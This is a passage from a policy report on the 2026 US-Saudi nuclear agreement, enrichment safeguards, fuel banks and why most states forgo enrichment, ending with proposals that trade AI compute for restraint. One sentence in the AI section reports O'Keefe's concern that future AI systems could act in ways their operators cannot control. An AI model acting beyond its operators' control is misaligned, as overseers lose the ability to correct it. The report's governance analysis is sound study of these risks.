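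A black box would not protect the plant from seizure or attack, and Yemen's Houthis have recently attacked Saudi infrastructure. The Arms Control Association adds that information could leak through the joint study before construction begins.

The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study did not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia would have to wait ten years before enriching on its own or with another foreign partner. This wait might be a restraint, although critics usually present it as a concession. Without a promise to wait, Saudi Arabia could legally start at once with its own uranium and foreign centrifuges, because US consent rights would not apply. The concession would be Washington's agreement in advance not to object after ten years. Menton finds the rest of the deal needlessly generous to a country whose nuclear programme has hardly begun.

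Nephew sees some merit in the study itself. If it found enrichment uneconomic and Saudi Arabia went ahead anyway, other governments would have a clear warning sign. The warning would be more reliable if neither side had a commercial interest in the result. The Association wants Congress to ask who will conduct the study and whether they have conflicts of interest.

### Safeguards at covered sites

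Instead of the Additional Protocol, the two governments signed a separate safeguards agreement that the IAEA is to carry out. The IAEA's Board of Governors must approve that agreement before any nuclear cooperation can begin. All enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication and reprocessing under the 123 agreement, and any related research, must take place at "covered sites".

The safeguards agreement includes several tools from the Additional Protocol. According to the Arms Control Association, Saudi Arabia must describe every building where the two countries cooperate, report relevant imports and exports, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. It must provide this information within 180 days and update it every year. Inspectors can visit a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and can take environmental samples. The model Additional Protocol has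 the same notice periods.

The difference is in where inspectors can go. Uranium mines and mills that Saudi Arabia runs alone appear to fall outside the agreement, so the IAEA might not know how much ore the country has. The agency also appears to have no right to visit undeclared sites. If a visit to a covered site leaves questions, the two governments only have to consult the IAEA about how to resolve them.

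This gap matters because a hidden plant could be very small. A plant with a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year, less than one percent of what a large reactor needs, would take nearly five years to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium. It would take about a year from 4.5 percent LEU and about four months from uranium enriched to 20 percent. Inspectors would probably notice if enriched uranium went missing from a declared plant, but they might never notice uranium missing from a mine they could not visit.

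The Additional Protocol could help to settle existing allegations about Saudi nuclear activities. The US government's assessment of the agreement mentions reports of a uranium ore processing facility built with Chinese help and of an undeclared nuclear site near Al Uyaynah. Saudi Arabia denied the first report and declined to comment on the second. The Association says there is no evidence that the kingdom has broken its treaty obligations, but inspectors with wider access would be better able to confirm that.

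Nephew suggests making inspections depend on whether Saudi Arabia enriches uranium. If it did not, the United States could accept the lighter inspections and apply black-box methods to everything it supplied, including reactor components. If Saudi Arabia did enrich, it would have to accept either the Additional Protocol or a regional inspectorate that gave its neighbours similar confidence. This compromise seems sensible, but inspectors would still be poorly equipped to find a secret programme in a country that claimed not to enrich.

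| | UAE, 2009 | South Korea, 2015 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at home | Banned | Possible with written US consent | Possible with written US consent |
| Required first step | None; the ban has no exception | Consultation in a joint commission | Two-year joint study |
| Ceiling | Not applicable | Below 20 percent | 5 percent with US technology, or up to 20 after another study |
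| American enrichment technology | No | No | Under consideration |
| Additional Protocol | Required before US exports | In force since 2004 | Not required |

### The case for the agreement

The administration presents the agreement as good for American industry and non-proliferation. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes it as the legal basis for a partnership worth billions of dollars over several decades. The deal calls for AP1000 reactors, which would benefit their designer, Westinghouse, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). Saudi Arabia has promised to work with "qualified suppliers" for its reactors, their fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle, and a side letter reportedly gives American companies some form of exclusivity.

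A supplier inside the Saudi programme would also have more influence over it than one that had refused to take part. Before the agreement, Saudi Arabia had invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, but not American ones, to bid for its two reactors. South Korea's experience partly supports the argument about influence, since the country stayed within a consent arrangement for ten years without building an enrichment plant. But South Korea depends on American military protection and had already promised not to enrich, so Saudi Arabia may be less patient.

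The argument about rivals is weaker for enrichment than for reactors. FDD finds no public evidence that Russia or China has offered Saudi Arabia enrichment or conversion technology, so the United States may be competing against a rival offer that does not exist.

The commercial benefits are uncertain too. The list of qualified suppliers can include any company that both governments accept, American or not. A Saudi enrichment plant would also compete with American companies for the reactors' fuel contracts, which can last for decades. And the United States is short of enrichment capacity, so the Arms Control Association fears that supplying Saudi Arabia could worsen the shortage.

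### Saudi threats and the question of precedent

Saudi Arabia's leaders have repeatedly linked their restraint to Iran's. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible", and in 2023 that if Iran got one, "we have to get one". The foreign minister said in 2022 that if Iran had an operational weapon, "all bets are off". The American assessment calls the crown prince's statements concerning but weighs them against the kingdom's repeated commitments to peaceful use.

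The threats make it harder to accept electricity as Saudi Arabia's only reason for wanting an enrichment plant. They do not show that it wants a bomb now, but a government that expects to need one quickly in a future crisis has an obvious reason to want latent capability beforehand. The plant would supply the component of a bomb that takes longest to build, and Saudi Arabia already has Chinese ballistic missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead.

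Opponents also worry about the agreement's effect on other countries. Squassoni (2026), in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn’t dead*, argues that it risks overturning 50 years of American non-proliferation policy. FDD thinks Russia and China might abandon their own restraint, and Turkey or Egypt might ask for similar terms. It also counts 51 countries with both a US nuclear agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and only two with the agreement but not the Protocol. The Protocol was thus a much more established standard than renouncing enrichment, so dropping it is a sharper break with American practice than dropping the renunciation.

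The two concessions also differ in how easily a later government could reverse them. Washington can still refuse enrichment in 2028 or 2029, but it has already given up its best opportunity to require the Additional Protocol, because Saudi Arabia will have the agreement without accepting the protocol.

### Would a Saudi plant meet the supplier group's criteria?

Signing the agreement does not breach the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 criteria, which would apply only if the United States transferred enrichment technology. Such a transfer would currently be hard to justify under the criteria.

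Without an Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia would have to qualify under the exception written for Argentina and Brazil. Its new safeguards agreement covers only sites of cooperation with the United States, whereas Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's whole nuclear programmes. American officials could still argue that the agreement is enough, since the IAEA will carry it out and the IAEA's Board must approve it. Even then, if the exception is only temporary, as Viski reads it, Saudi Arabia would eventually have to accept the Protocol, which it has refused to do.

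The criteria also require export controls, and the United States acknowledges in its assessment that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". The kingdom could pass the necessary laws during the two-year study. According to the Arms Control Association, the public assessment does not address how departing from the Protocol condition might affect the criteria.

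Since the guidelines are non-binding, the United States could go ahead regardless, at the cost of weakening rules that it spent seven years negotiating.

### Can the UAE reopen its agreement?

Critics of the Saudi deal often suggest that the UAE could now escape its ban on enrichment. *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from Senator Jeff Merkley's office, warns that the UAE could "opt out" of both the ban and the Additional Protocol. JINSA's *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race* makes a similar argument.

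Once the Saudi agreement takes effect, the equal-terms clause will entitle the UAE to ask for talks, but the ban will remain unless Washington agrees to change it. The UAE would also have to amend its 2009 law before it could enrich. Its Additional Protocol is a separate agreement with the IAEA, so renegotiating with Washington would not end it.

The UAE would have a stronger political case. It could ask for a joint enrichment study of its own, and American officials would struggle to explain why a country with four working reactors and a good record should have worse terms than Saudi Arabia, which has no working reactors. Nephew describes relations between the two countries as rocky, which would make unequal treatment harder to tolerate. However, the UAE already buys its fuel from several suppliers and would gain little economically from an enrichment plant.

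### Effects on talks with Iran

Iran has long objected to restrictions that other states without nuclear weapons do not face. Trump has suggested suspending Iranian enrichment for 15 to 20 years, and the Arms Control Association expects Iran to resist this more strongly if Saudi Arabia could have the technology much sooner. Republican Senator John Barrasso has warned that the Saudi deal could make it harder to get Iran to stop enriching.

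The Saudi agreement will probably affect talks with Iran less on enrichment than on inspections. Iran was already refusing to give up enrichment, so the agreement only gives it another argument. However, Iran has applied the Additional Protocol before, and inspectors will need broad access to account for its uranium after the bombing of its nuclear sites. American negotiators will now have to ask Iran to accept the Protocol when they did not require it of Saudi Arabia, Iran's main regional rival.

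Saudi Arabia has promised to match any Iranian bomb. Such threats also give Iran more reason to preserve its own latent capability if it believes that Saudi Arabia is acquiring the same. Joint ownership of a regional plant might have eased this rivalry, but the Association points out that countries have less reason to seek a regional solution if each can negotiate its own terms with Washington.

### Congress and the remaining conditions

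In September, House Democrats introduced a resolution to block the agreement (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced another in October, and on 1 December said they expected the Senate to vote late that week or early the next. The Express Tribune considered the resolution unlikely to pass both houses, which Republicans control until January, and Trump could veto it if it did. A 3 December analysis from AGSI, a Washington institute on the Gulf states, predicted that the agreement would enter into force later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

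Democrats will control both houses from January, and Merkley and Markey have promised to keep trying to stop the agreement or add restrictions. Congress could pass a separate law allowing nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia only if it accepts the Additional Protocol, much as Congress once set conditions for exports to China. Such a law would also face a veto, but the next Congress could use hearings to press for publication of the side letters.

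On 23 July Trump wrote that the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such requirement, and the administration sent it to Congress unchanged. White House officials still say cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins, and Saudi officials have avoided contradicting them. The agreement could therefore be in force for some time before the United States supplies anything under it.

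## Why most states declined

Only the UAE and Taiwan have promised the United States in a binding agreement not to enrich uranium. No country appears to have bought fuel from the IAEA's bank, and no group of countries since the 1970s has founded a shared enrichment company comparable to Urenco or Eurodif. There are five common explanations: the commercial market already supplied the fuel, governments valued the option that enrichment gives them, they distrusted the suppliers, they objected to unequal rules, and the suppliers undercut one another. Each is true of some countries, but they do not apply equally to the few that were likely to enrich.

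### What fuel insurance is worth

A supply guarantee adds little for a country that can easily buy enrichment. A one-gigawatt reactor needs about 125,000 SWU a year, which would cost roughly $25 million at the end-of-June 2026 spot price of $200 per SWU. That price was above the earlier peak of $163 in 2009 and nearly six times the low of $34 in August 2018. American reactor owners paid much less in 2025, an average of $108.70 per SWU, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). Many of their contracts probably predate the price rise.

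Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that suppliers cut the country off and the reactor stands idle for a year. If it normally runs 90 percent of the time, it would have produced about 7.9 million megawatt-hours that year. If replacement electricity costs $50 more per megawatt-hour, the country loses about $394 million. With a 1 percent annual chance, the expected loss is about $3.9 million a year.

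The cost of a small national plant is harder to estimate. Wood and colleagues used three times the market price as an example of an uneconomic cost, which would be $600 per SWU today.

| For one large reactor | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Buying enrichment at the spot price of $200 | $25 million |
| Buying it at the average US price of $108.70 | $14 million |
| Expected loss from a 1 percent chance of a one-year cut-off | $4 million |
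| Interest on a year's stock of LEU | $3 million |
| Running a national plant at $600 per SWU | $75 million |

On these figures, a fuel bank that worked perfectly would save the country about $4 million a year, or a twentieth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. That probably overstates the bank's value, because the country could protect itself instead by storing a year's supply of LEU. The stock would cost about $65 million, excluding conversion, at $200 per SWU and EIA's 2025 spot price of $76 per pound of uranium. Interest on that at 5 percent would be about $3 million a year.

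A national plant is much worse value as insurance. It costs $50 million a year more than buying, so it would be worth the money only if the government expected a year-long cut-off about once every eight years. The plant would also need about 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, which most countries would have to import.

The expected loss is higher for a country that cannot replace all the lost electricity. If a tenth of the reactor's output went unreplaced and each missing megawatt-hour cost the economy $5,000, the expected loss would be about $43 million a year, almost as much as the extra cost of the enrichment plant. A small country with an isolated grid might take the risk much more seriously than one connected to its neighbours. But a stock of fuel would protect it for a fraction of the price of a plant.

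The IAEA's 2005 expert group drew a similar conclusion from the industry's behaviour. The group reasoned that companies would already have created a fuel bank if one could improve efficiency and raise profits. It saw a multilateral bank as a way of sharing costs.

The market explanation accounts well for countries such as Spain, Finland and Mexico, which run reactors on imported fuel and have neither built enrichment plants nor needed a guarantee. It does not explain Brazil, Iran or Saudi Arabia, which have all wanted enrichment even though imported fuel would have been cheaper.

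### Which decisions a guarantee could change

A fuel bank prevents an enrichment plant only if a government would build the plant without the bank but not with it. Let *k* be the extra yearly cost of a plant compared with buying fuel, *L* the expected yearly loss from a supply cut-off, and *v* the value the government puts on enrichment for all reasons other than fuel security, including prestige, industrial benefits and the option of building a bomb.

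Without a bank, the government builds if *v* + *L* is greater than *k*, because the plant also protects it against a cut-off. With a perfect bank it already has that protection, so it builds only if *v* alone is greater than *k*. The bank therefore changes the decision only when

$$k - L < v < k$$

If *k* is $50 million and *L* is $4 million, this covers governments that value enrichment at between $46 million and $50 million a year. Governments that value it less would not have built a plant anyway, and those that value it more will build one regardless.

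No government calculates this precisely, but the range is so narrow that even large errors would matter little. Requiring the state to renounce enrichment in return for the insurance would not widen the range, because a government above it would refuse. The fuel banks' sponsors may therefore have lost less than it seems by dropping that condition. A binding promise could still matter later, if a government with no interest in enrichment was replaced by one that wanted it.

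To change more decisions, suppliers have to offer something worth more than fuel insurance and withhold it from countries that enrich. The UAE received access to reactors containing American technology and kept Washington's confidence. If a similar package were worth $100 million a year to a government, it could persuade that government to forgo enrichment it valued at up to $150 million. The renunciation matters here because without it the government could accept the package and still build the plant.

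The extra cost of a plant also falls as a country's reactor fleet grows. South Korea would pay about $500 million a year at the spot price for enrichment to supply twenty large reactors. A plant to replace those purchases would be nearly as large as the one Urenco first planned for New Mexico, so it might cost little more than importing. In that case, fuel insurance would have almost no effect on the decision, because even a slight interest in enrichment would justify building.

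The schemes mostly attract states that had no plan to enrich. The UAE had given up enrichment as policy a year before it signed its renunciation agreement, and Taiwan already observed the restriction it accepted. Ghana and Senegal joined the Bush administration's fuel partnership though neither had a power reactor. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which had all developed enrichment, abstained when the IAEA's Board approved the fuel bank.

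Countries that made no binding promise have mostly behaved like those that did. Jordan, Vietnam, Mexico, the Philippines and Singapore made no binding renunciation, and none has built an enrichment plant. Comparing members with non-members therefore reveals little about what a scheme achieved. The informative cases are countries close to deciding whether to enrich, and there are very few of them.

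### What the option to enrich is worth

The IAEA's experts listed four reasons, apart from weapons, why a state might want its own enrichment plant. It might want to depend less on foreign suppliers, for instance because it was short of foreign currency. It might have had bad experiences with those suppliers. It might expect prestige and benefits for its industry, or hope that a technical advantage would let it undercut existing plants. The experts thought an outside guarantee of supply would address only the first two.

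A fifth reason is the possibility of building a bomb, and political scientists have tried to measure its value. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) built a dataset of every known enrichment and reprocessing plant from 1939 to 2012. They searched public sources on the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, and included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, 10 of which went on to build nuclear weapons. About 60 percent of the plants had some military purpose, and 21 of the countries had built at least one in secret.

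Fuhrmann and Tkach tested whether latency protects a country from attack. They took an existing statistical model of conflict between 1945 and 2000, which paired possible challengers with possible targets in each year, and added a variable for whether each country had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant but no nuclear weapons. With the other variables held at their averages, a target with latency was nearly 40 percent less likely to face a military dispute. This result held after they accounted for active weapons programmes. Challengers with latency seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but that result lost statistical significance when the model included weapons programmes.

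The authors describe these results as preliminary and report a correlation, which may not be causal. Their measure is also broad, treating a laboratory that could separate tiny amounts of plutonium, such as Yugoslavia's, the same as a commercial enrichment plant in Japan. The Netherlands counts as latent too, though its NATO membership presumably deters attackers more than its centrifuges do.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached the opposite conclusion. Using a different research design, they compared several measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected it to do Iran more economic and military harm than good after the 2015 nuclear deal. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 fit that prediction, though Iran is only one case and had by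 then gone far beyond the deal's limits.

Fuhrmann developed the argument for deterrence in a 2024 book, *Influence Without Arms*. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter on the theory, he describes three ways a country without a bomb might deter an attack. It can threaten to build one if attacked, threaten to build one during a long war and use it, or leave an enemy unsure whether it already has one. War on the Rocks, an online journal on military affairs, gives North Korea as an example of the third. In the early 1990s the CIA thought there was a 50-50 chance that North Korea already had one or two weapons, which may have influenced American officials considering an attack in 1994. An enrichment or reprocessing plant makes all three strategies more likely to work, but Fuhrmann thinks they face serious obstacles. His view falls between those of the sceptics and those who regard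 latency as a substitute for a bomb.

A state can also use latency to bargain, by threatening to build nuclear weapons unless a great power makes concessions. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe, 2023) draws on the histories of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, and finds that more latency seldom brings more bargaining power. The state has to convince the great power both that it will build a bomb if it gets nothing and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. In an earlier version of the theory, which the Carnegie Endowment summarised in 2017, Volpe explains that moving closer to a bomb makes the threat more credible but means that the state must do more to prove its restraint. The best bargaining position is therefore around the point where a state becomes able to produce bomb material.

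If Volpe is right, a government with an early-stage enrichment programme has something valuable to bargain with, and would be foolish to trade it for a fuel guarantee. His theory also helps explain why offers to Iran became harder to agree on as its programme grew. By 2025 Iran was so close to having bomb material that it would have had to give up a great deal to convince anyone that it had stopped.

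The studies do not settle whether latency makes a country safer, but governments act on what they believe. A government that spends $10 billion a year on defence would find a plant costing an extra $50 million a year worthwhile if it valued latency at just half a percent of its defence budget. The possible consequences, including sanctions and air strikes, are much worse than the expense of the plant, and they probably explain better than any fuel guarantee why most governments have not tried to build one.

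### Distrust, unequal rules and rival suppliers

A state that distrusts one supplier can buy from others, so distrust alone is a weak reason to build an enrichment plant. Ukraine, which had strong reason to distrust Russia, bought from Urenco, and the UAE divided its enrichment contracts among three companies. Building a plant makes more sense for a government that expects all the suppliers to act together against it, as they might under international sanctions. Suppliers usually already suspect such a government of wanting a bomb, so this broader distrust and interest in a weapons option tend to occur in the same countries.

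Enrichment also comes from fewer companies than countries. EIA reports that American reactor owners bought enrichment from four sellers in 2025. Russia provided 26 percent of it, the United States 23 percent, France 18 percent, Britain 14 percent and the Netherlands 8 percent. Urenco owns the commercial plants in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, so it accounted for up to 45 percent. A country that lost access to Urenco, Orano and Russia would have few alternatives besides China.

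A promise from suppliers does little to remedy this kind of distrust. The IAEA's experts considered a "virtual" fuel bank, in which suppliers would set aside material in their own stores, and noted that the material would be in the countries the bank's customers trusted least. The IAEA's physical reserve in Kazakhstan avoids that problem, but Nephew and Clawson observe that it too failed to persuade Iran to turn off its centrifuges.

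The United States itself has preferred domestic plants to guarantees. In January 2026 the Department of Energy announced three awards of $900 million each for domestic enrichment plants, one for ordinary reactor fuel and two for the more highly enriched fuel that some new reactors need. The $2.7 billion total is 18 times what donors gave to the IAEA's bank. The United States has far more reactors to supply and already has nuclear weapons, so latency is not a concern with its plants. But other governments may reasonably notice that it did not think it could rely on the world market.

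The objection to unequal rules explains opposition to Bush's 2004 proposal and Jordan's refusal of a binding renunciation. It explains less about the fuel bank, which has never required members to give anything up. Many governments were still suspicious because they expected voluntary arrangements to become compulsory. Some experts did want stricter limits. Volpe (2013) reports in *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that William Tobey, a former American official, argued at a 2013 conference in Seoul that stopping the spread of enrichment mattered far more than putting it under international management.

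Equal treatment seems to matter most to governments with a rival. The UAE gave up enrichment on the understanding that its neighbours would get no better terms, and Saudi Arabia has compared its own rights with Iran's. A regional rule might therefore attract countries that would refuse the same restriction if it applied only to them, though each would have to trust the others to comply.

The last explanation is competition among suppliers. A country that dislikes American conditions can buy reactors from Russia or China, since neither asks customers to renounce enrichment. It would have far fewer options if it wanted an enrichment plant, because suppliers rarely sell them to countries without nuclear weapons.

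Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, studied this rarer kind of trade, which he called sensitive nuclear assistance, in two articles published in 2009. He compiled a dataset of cases in which a state helped another that had no nuclear weapons to design one, gave it bomb material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Using statistical models, he found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Commercial motives did little to explain which states provided the help. Suppliers were more likely to help a country that shared an enemy with them, and less likely to help one they could threaten with conventional forces, because a bomb would remove that advantage.

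Kroenig's results suggest that competition for sales is less dangerous than a supplier's strategic reasons to help. However, his data leave out plants that countries built without foreign help. In Fuhrmann and Tkach's broader dataset, 27 of the 31 countries received state-approved foreign help with at least one plant, but only 70 of the 241 plants involved any. Most countries that wanted enrichment or reprocessing could build further plants on their own once they had started.

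The market explanation fits the most countries, but the value of keeping a nuclear option open best explains the few refusals that mattered most. Distrust and resentment of unequal rules made those refusals firmer and easier to defend in public. Competition among suppliers mainly explains why countries that wanted reactors could turn down American terms.

### Five attempts between 1975 and 1987

Governments had already looked for alternatives to national fuel plants after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The oil crisis had led them to expect many new reactors, and they worried less about enrichment than about reprocessing, which would have put large amounts of plutonium into commercial use. The IAEA's expert group reviewed five international efforts that followed, none of which produced a working arrangement.

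The first was an IAEA study, from 1975 to 1977, of regional fuel centres where several countries would pool their spent fuel and reprocess it together. The study found the idea technically sound but predicted difficulties with technology transfer, physical protection and the risk that the host would obstruct its partners.

The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, from 1977 to 1980, was the most ambitious of these efforts. Participants hoped to find a technical fix, such as a fuel cycle that was much harder to use for weapons. After three years they concluded that no fuel cycle was inherently better than the others for non-proliferation, and that technical measures could not make up for weaknesses in the political system. They also discussed preparing for supply emergencies with an international fuel bank and a "safety net" under which suppliers would cover for one another, but they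 considered a competitive market the best assurance of supply.

The IAEA's Statute already lets the agency hold plutonium that a country does not immediately need. From 1978 to 1982, a group on international plutonium storage tried to work out how the agency should store this plutonium and when to return it, but the group could not agree.

The Committee on Assurances of Supply considered the fuel bank and the safety net from 1980 to 1987. It published forecasts of uranium supply and demand but could not agree on either the emergency arrangements or the principles of nuclear trade. Many countries without nuclear power rejected any partial agreement, so the fuel arrangements could not be adopted until everything else was agreed. A fuel bank would have brought these countries no immediate benefit, while the wording of the principles might have limited them later. The committee then suspended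 its work. A United Nations conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation in 1987, which had taken seven years to arrange, also ended without specific conclusions.

The expert group thought these efforts failed mainly because governments could not agree on what a country had to promise to take part. Countries that planned to reprocess plutonium also had different goals from those that did not, and worried more about suppliers cutting them off. Bruno Pellaud, who chaired the group, mainly blamed a lack of political will in his article for the IAEA's bulletin. He wrote that governments had not considered proliferation serious enough, that the economic incentives were seldom decisive, and that national pride and hopes of industrial benefits discouraged sharing.

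The slowdown in nuclear construction also made reprocessing plants less urgent in the industrial countries, which had fewer reactors on order, and by the end of the 1980s governments had largely lost interest. Participants at a 1997 IAEA symposium blamed the earlier failures on a mismatch between governments, which wanted political legitimacy and public support, and companies, which wanted workable technology and a profit.

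The idea of a fuel bank was about thirty years old when the IAEA's Board approved one in 2010. The bank succeeded where the committee had failed, partly because donors paid for it and its sponsors stopped asking for commitments.

### The same fourteen countries

The schemes were meant to limit the number of countries that enrich uranium, and that number has hardly changed since Bush's speech in 2004. The number of states that signed up may therefore be the wrong measure of their success.

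| | 2004 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running an enrichment plant | Brazil, Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Netherlands, Pakistan, Russia, United States | The same eleven and North Korea |
| Small, idle or halted programme | Argentina (idle), Iran (suspended) | Argentina (restarted on a small scale in 2015), Iran (halted after the strikes of June 2025) |
| Suspected secret programme | North Korea | None confirmed |

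The same fourteen countries appear in both columns. The count excludes laboratory experiments and Israel, whose suspected enrichment work is unconfirmed, and it may miss undiscovered plants. But as far as is publicly known, no country that lacked an enrichment programme in 2004 has built a plant since. Libya gave up its programme shortly before 2004.

About twenty of the roughly thirty countries with nuclear power have no enrichment plant. In the mid-2000s, many people expected enrichment to spread further than it has. ElBaradei said in 2004 that about 40 countries were capable of making nuclear weapons, and interest in nuclear power grew in the following years. Belarus and the UAE started their first power reactors in 2020, and both buy their fuel abroad.

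Fuhrmann and Tkach, who looked at a longer period, similarly found that the number of countries with working enrichment or reprocessing plants had been fairly steady since the early 1970s. It peaked in 1987 at 22 countries with 99 plants. The number of plants fell sharply after the Cold War as Russia and the United States closed many of theirs.

The schemes are at most part of the reason most states do not enrich uranium. The number of states that enrich was already stable before the fuel banks or the UAE agreement existed, and most of the others have never promised not to. Cheap imported fuel, the difficulty of building centrifuges, export controls and American pressure on allies are all more likely causes. Still, the small number of signatories does not show that the policy failed, since there was little need to make governments sign if most had no wish to enrich.

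The count also leaves out changes within the fourteen. Iran went from a small, suspended pilot plant to a large stock of highly enriched uranium, and North Korea went from a suspected programme to working plants and an arsenal. The growth in latency since 2004 that has caused the most alarm was in these two countries, which already had programmes, and a fuel guarantee was unlikely to change either government's mind.

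South Korea or Saudi Arabia could be the first addition to the list in more than twenty years, although both can already buy all the fuel they need.

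## Offers of computing power in return for restraint

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually called frontier AI, need enormous amounts of compute. The term refers both to the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models and to the number of operations they perform. A few companies in a few countries make the best chips, and most governments want more of them. Since 2023, several authors have proposed bargains, loosely resembling the nuclear ones, in which a country would gain access to compute or finished AI systems in return for accepting limits on its own AI development.

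No arrangement in force trades compute for a promise not to develop frontier AI. The United States attaches conditions to the chips it lets other countries buy, but these conditions mainly concern security, resale and Chinese access. Public computing programmes in Europe and plans discussed at the United Nations do not require restraint.

### Chips for countries that regulate AI

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) describes the most complete bargain. O'Keefe worries that future AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon or act in ways their operators cannot control. Countries that joined would hold their own frontier AI developers to common safety standards. Those that stood to gain most from AI would share the benefits with other members, especially poorer ones. All members would coordinate export controls to stop outsiders from building dangerous systems.

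The United States and its allies would be the suppliers because, by O'Keefe's figures, they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved capacity for running them, support for a domestic AI industry, and cash.

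O'Keefe warns that a country might accept chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), then leave the agreement and keep them. The IAEA's expert group similarly worried that a host country might seize a shared enrichment plant. A supplier could reduce the risk by keeping the chips in its own country and offering remote access, which it can switch off. But a government that distrusts the supplier would value remote access less, just as Russia's uranium reserve offers little to a country that fears a Russian cut-off.

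Under O'Keefe's proposal, an international body would write the safety standards and send inspectors. Members would also evaluate one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence agencies as well. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software. O'Keefe draws on the NPT and the IAEA, and compares the control of chips to the control of highly enriched uranium, but calls the comparison imperfect because chips have far more harmless uses.

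Members would promise less than the UAE did in 2009, because a country could still develop frontier AI if it met the safety standards. The plan is therefore a conditional export limit, not a renunciation agreement. It resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 criteria, which also depend on the buyer's conduct.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the condition more precise by proposing that an International AI Agency certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", which Belfield presents as an NPT for AI, countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips, so access to chips would be a key incentive to join. This is also an export limit, and a country that lost its certificate could presumably no longer import chips but would keep those it already had.

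Both plans rely on governments to regulate their own industries strictly. O'Keefe admits that this may fail if governments start developing frontier AI themselves or want to protect a national champion. A government that sees AI as a military asset would be regulating its own weapons programme, and the NPT's inspectors have never had to rely on a government to do that.

### One laboratory for many countries

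Other authors propose that countries develop AI together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which members would share the cost of a large computing cluster. Businesses in member countries could then use the project's models over the internet without receiving the weights. This arrangement resembles Eurodif, whose foreign partners received enriched uranium but never learned the enrichment technology.

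In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would fund it, share its benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It therefore combines the equivalent of a jointly owned enrichment plant with a renunciation agreement, and comes closer than the other proposals to compensating countries for giving up frontier AI. But the proposal doesn't settle how governments would agree to the moratorium or what rules would enforce it, the same issues that most of the nuclear schemes failed over.

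*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis and a different group of co-authors, examines the motives for such sharing. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, the paper suggests that sharing might appeal to leading AI countries that want a larger share of the world market. The review adds that sharing AI resources could persuade countries far from the frontier to join an agreement. The paper surveys options and does not propose a particular bargain, so it does not specify what a country would promise, who would inspect it or what the penalty for a breach would be.

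The value of the offer is also uncertain. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would spread access to AI, but identifies significant obstacles to societies benefiting from access alone. It therefore questions whether funding the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other kinds of development aid. Fuel banks have a similar weakness, because they supply uranium but not finished fuel.

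A joint project can also aim to expand capability rather than limit it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges a group of countries it calls "bridge powers" to build frontier models together. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, and argues that a partnership is essential to the members' sovereignty, security and economic growth. Members would supply the compute and receive the models, much as Urenco's founders shared costs to obtain a technology that each wanted. If the plan succeeded, the world would have one more frontier developer.

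### Limits that apply to every country

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asks for much more restraint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction, drafted it as a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades. They would receive no compute in return, but would keep today's safe applications and gain whatever protection the halt provided.

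The draft caps any training run at 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 5\times10^{14}} = 1.25\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds}$$

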